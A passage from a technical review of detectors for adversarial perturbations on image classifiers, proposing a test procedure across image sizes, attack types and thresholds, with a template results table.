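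Detectors trained only on clean images cannot overfit to a particular attack, but a small perturbation does not stand out when clean photographs vary widely. In Rojas's tests with PGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best detector combined distances from several network layers, using weights learned from FGSM examples, and outperformed the student–teacher detector.

Some detectors fall between the two approaches. Liang and colleagues chose their rounding levels and smoothing filter using FGSM examples, and Rojas used FGSM images to select the final student networks but trained them only on clean data. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calibrates a detector on clean images alone and tests it on ImageNet. The detector looks for sudden changes between the classifier's layers, assuming that an attack strongly disturbs a few layers. It doesn't use pixel residuals, but it requires access to the classifier's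 internal layers.

### A test that would expose these failures

A useful test has to separate perturbation size, image size and the type of attack. Minimum-norm attacks are essential. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) traces its detector's weakness against DeepFool and CW on ImageNet to the smaller change per pixel in larger images, which a test with one fixed ε would miss. The following procedure covers the failures described so far:

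1. Shrink the same large photographs to several widths, such as 64, 128, 224 and 512 pixels. At each size, train a classifier of the same design on the same classes, and report its accuracy on clean images.
2. Attack only images that the classifier labels correctly. Run FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255, 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, then DeepFool, and CW at low and high confidence.
3. For each image, find the smallest ε at which PGD succeeds, and include that version as well.
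4. Round every attacked image to 8 bits and run the classifier again. Count only the images that still fool it, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation.
5. Set the detector's threshold separately at each image size, using one batch of clean images and a limit of 1% or 5% false positives. Measure the actual rate on a second batch, and keep the threshold the same for all attacks.
6. If the detector trained on attacks, name them and repeat the test with each type of attack left out of training.
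7. Add random noise of the same size to clean images and record how many the detector flags.

Step 7 shows whether the detector responds only to attacks or to any noise. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) includes this check for a detector used on road scenes. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flagged 6% of images with Gaussian noise at strength 1 and 96% at strength 8. A detector like this might also flag photographs from a noisy camera.

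The number of successful attacks in a test also affects how precisely it measures the detection rate. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 successful attacks and about 3 with 1,000.

A separate round of testing should give the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Rojas did this with a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier while keeping the anomaly score low, and tried 12 balances between the two goals. The attack got past every detector tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a high success rate.

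The results table could look like this, with the remaining sizes and attacks added in the same way:

| Width | Clean accuracy | Attack | Setting | Successes / attempts | RMS change, in levels | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | | PGD | ε = 8/255 | | | | |
| 64 | | PGD | Smallest ε that works | | | | |
| 64 | | CW-L2 | κ = 0 | | | | |
| 512 | | PGD | ε = 8/255 | | | | |
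| 512 | | PGD | Smallest ε that works | | | | |
| 512 | | CW-L2 | κ = 0 | | | | |

If a detector misses small perturbations, its detection rate will be close to its false positive rate in the "smallest ε" and CW rows. If larger images make this worse, the detection rate in those rows will fall as image size increases from 64 to 512 pixels, even when clean accuracy and attack success stay about the same. A detector that, like feature squeezing, is weak against large perturbations will do worst in the rows with a large ε.
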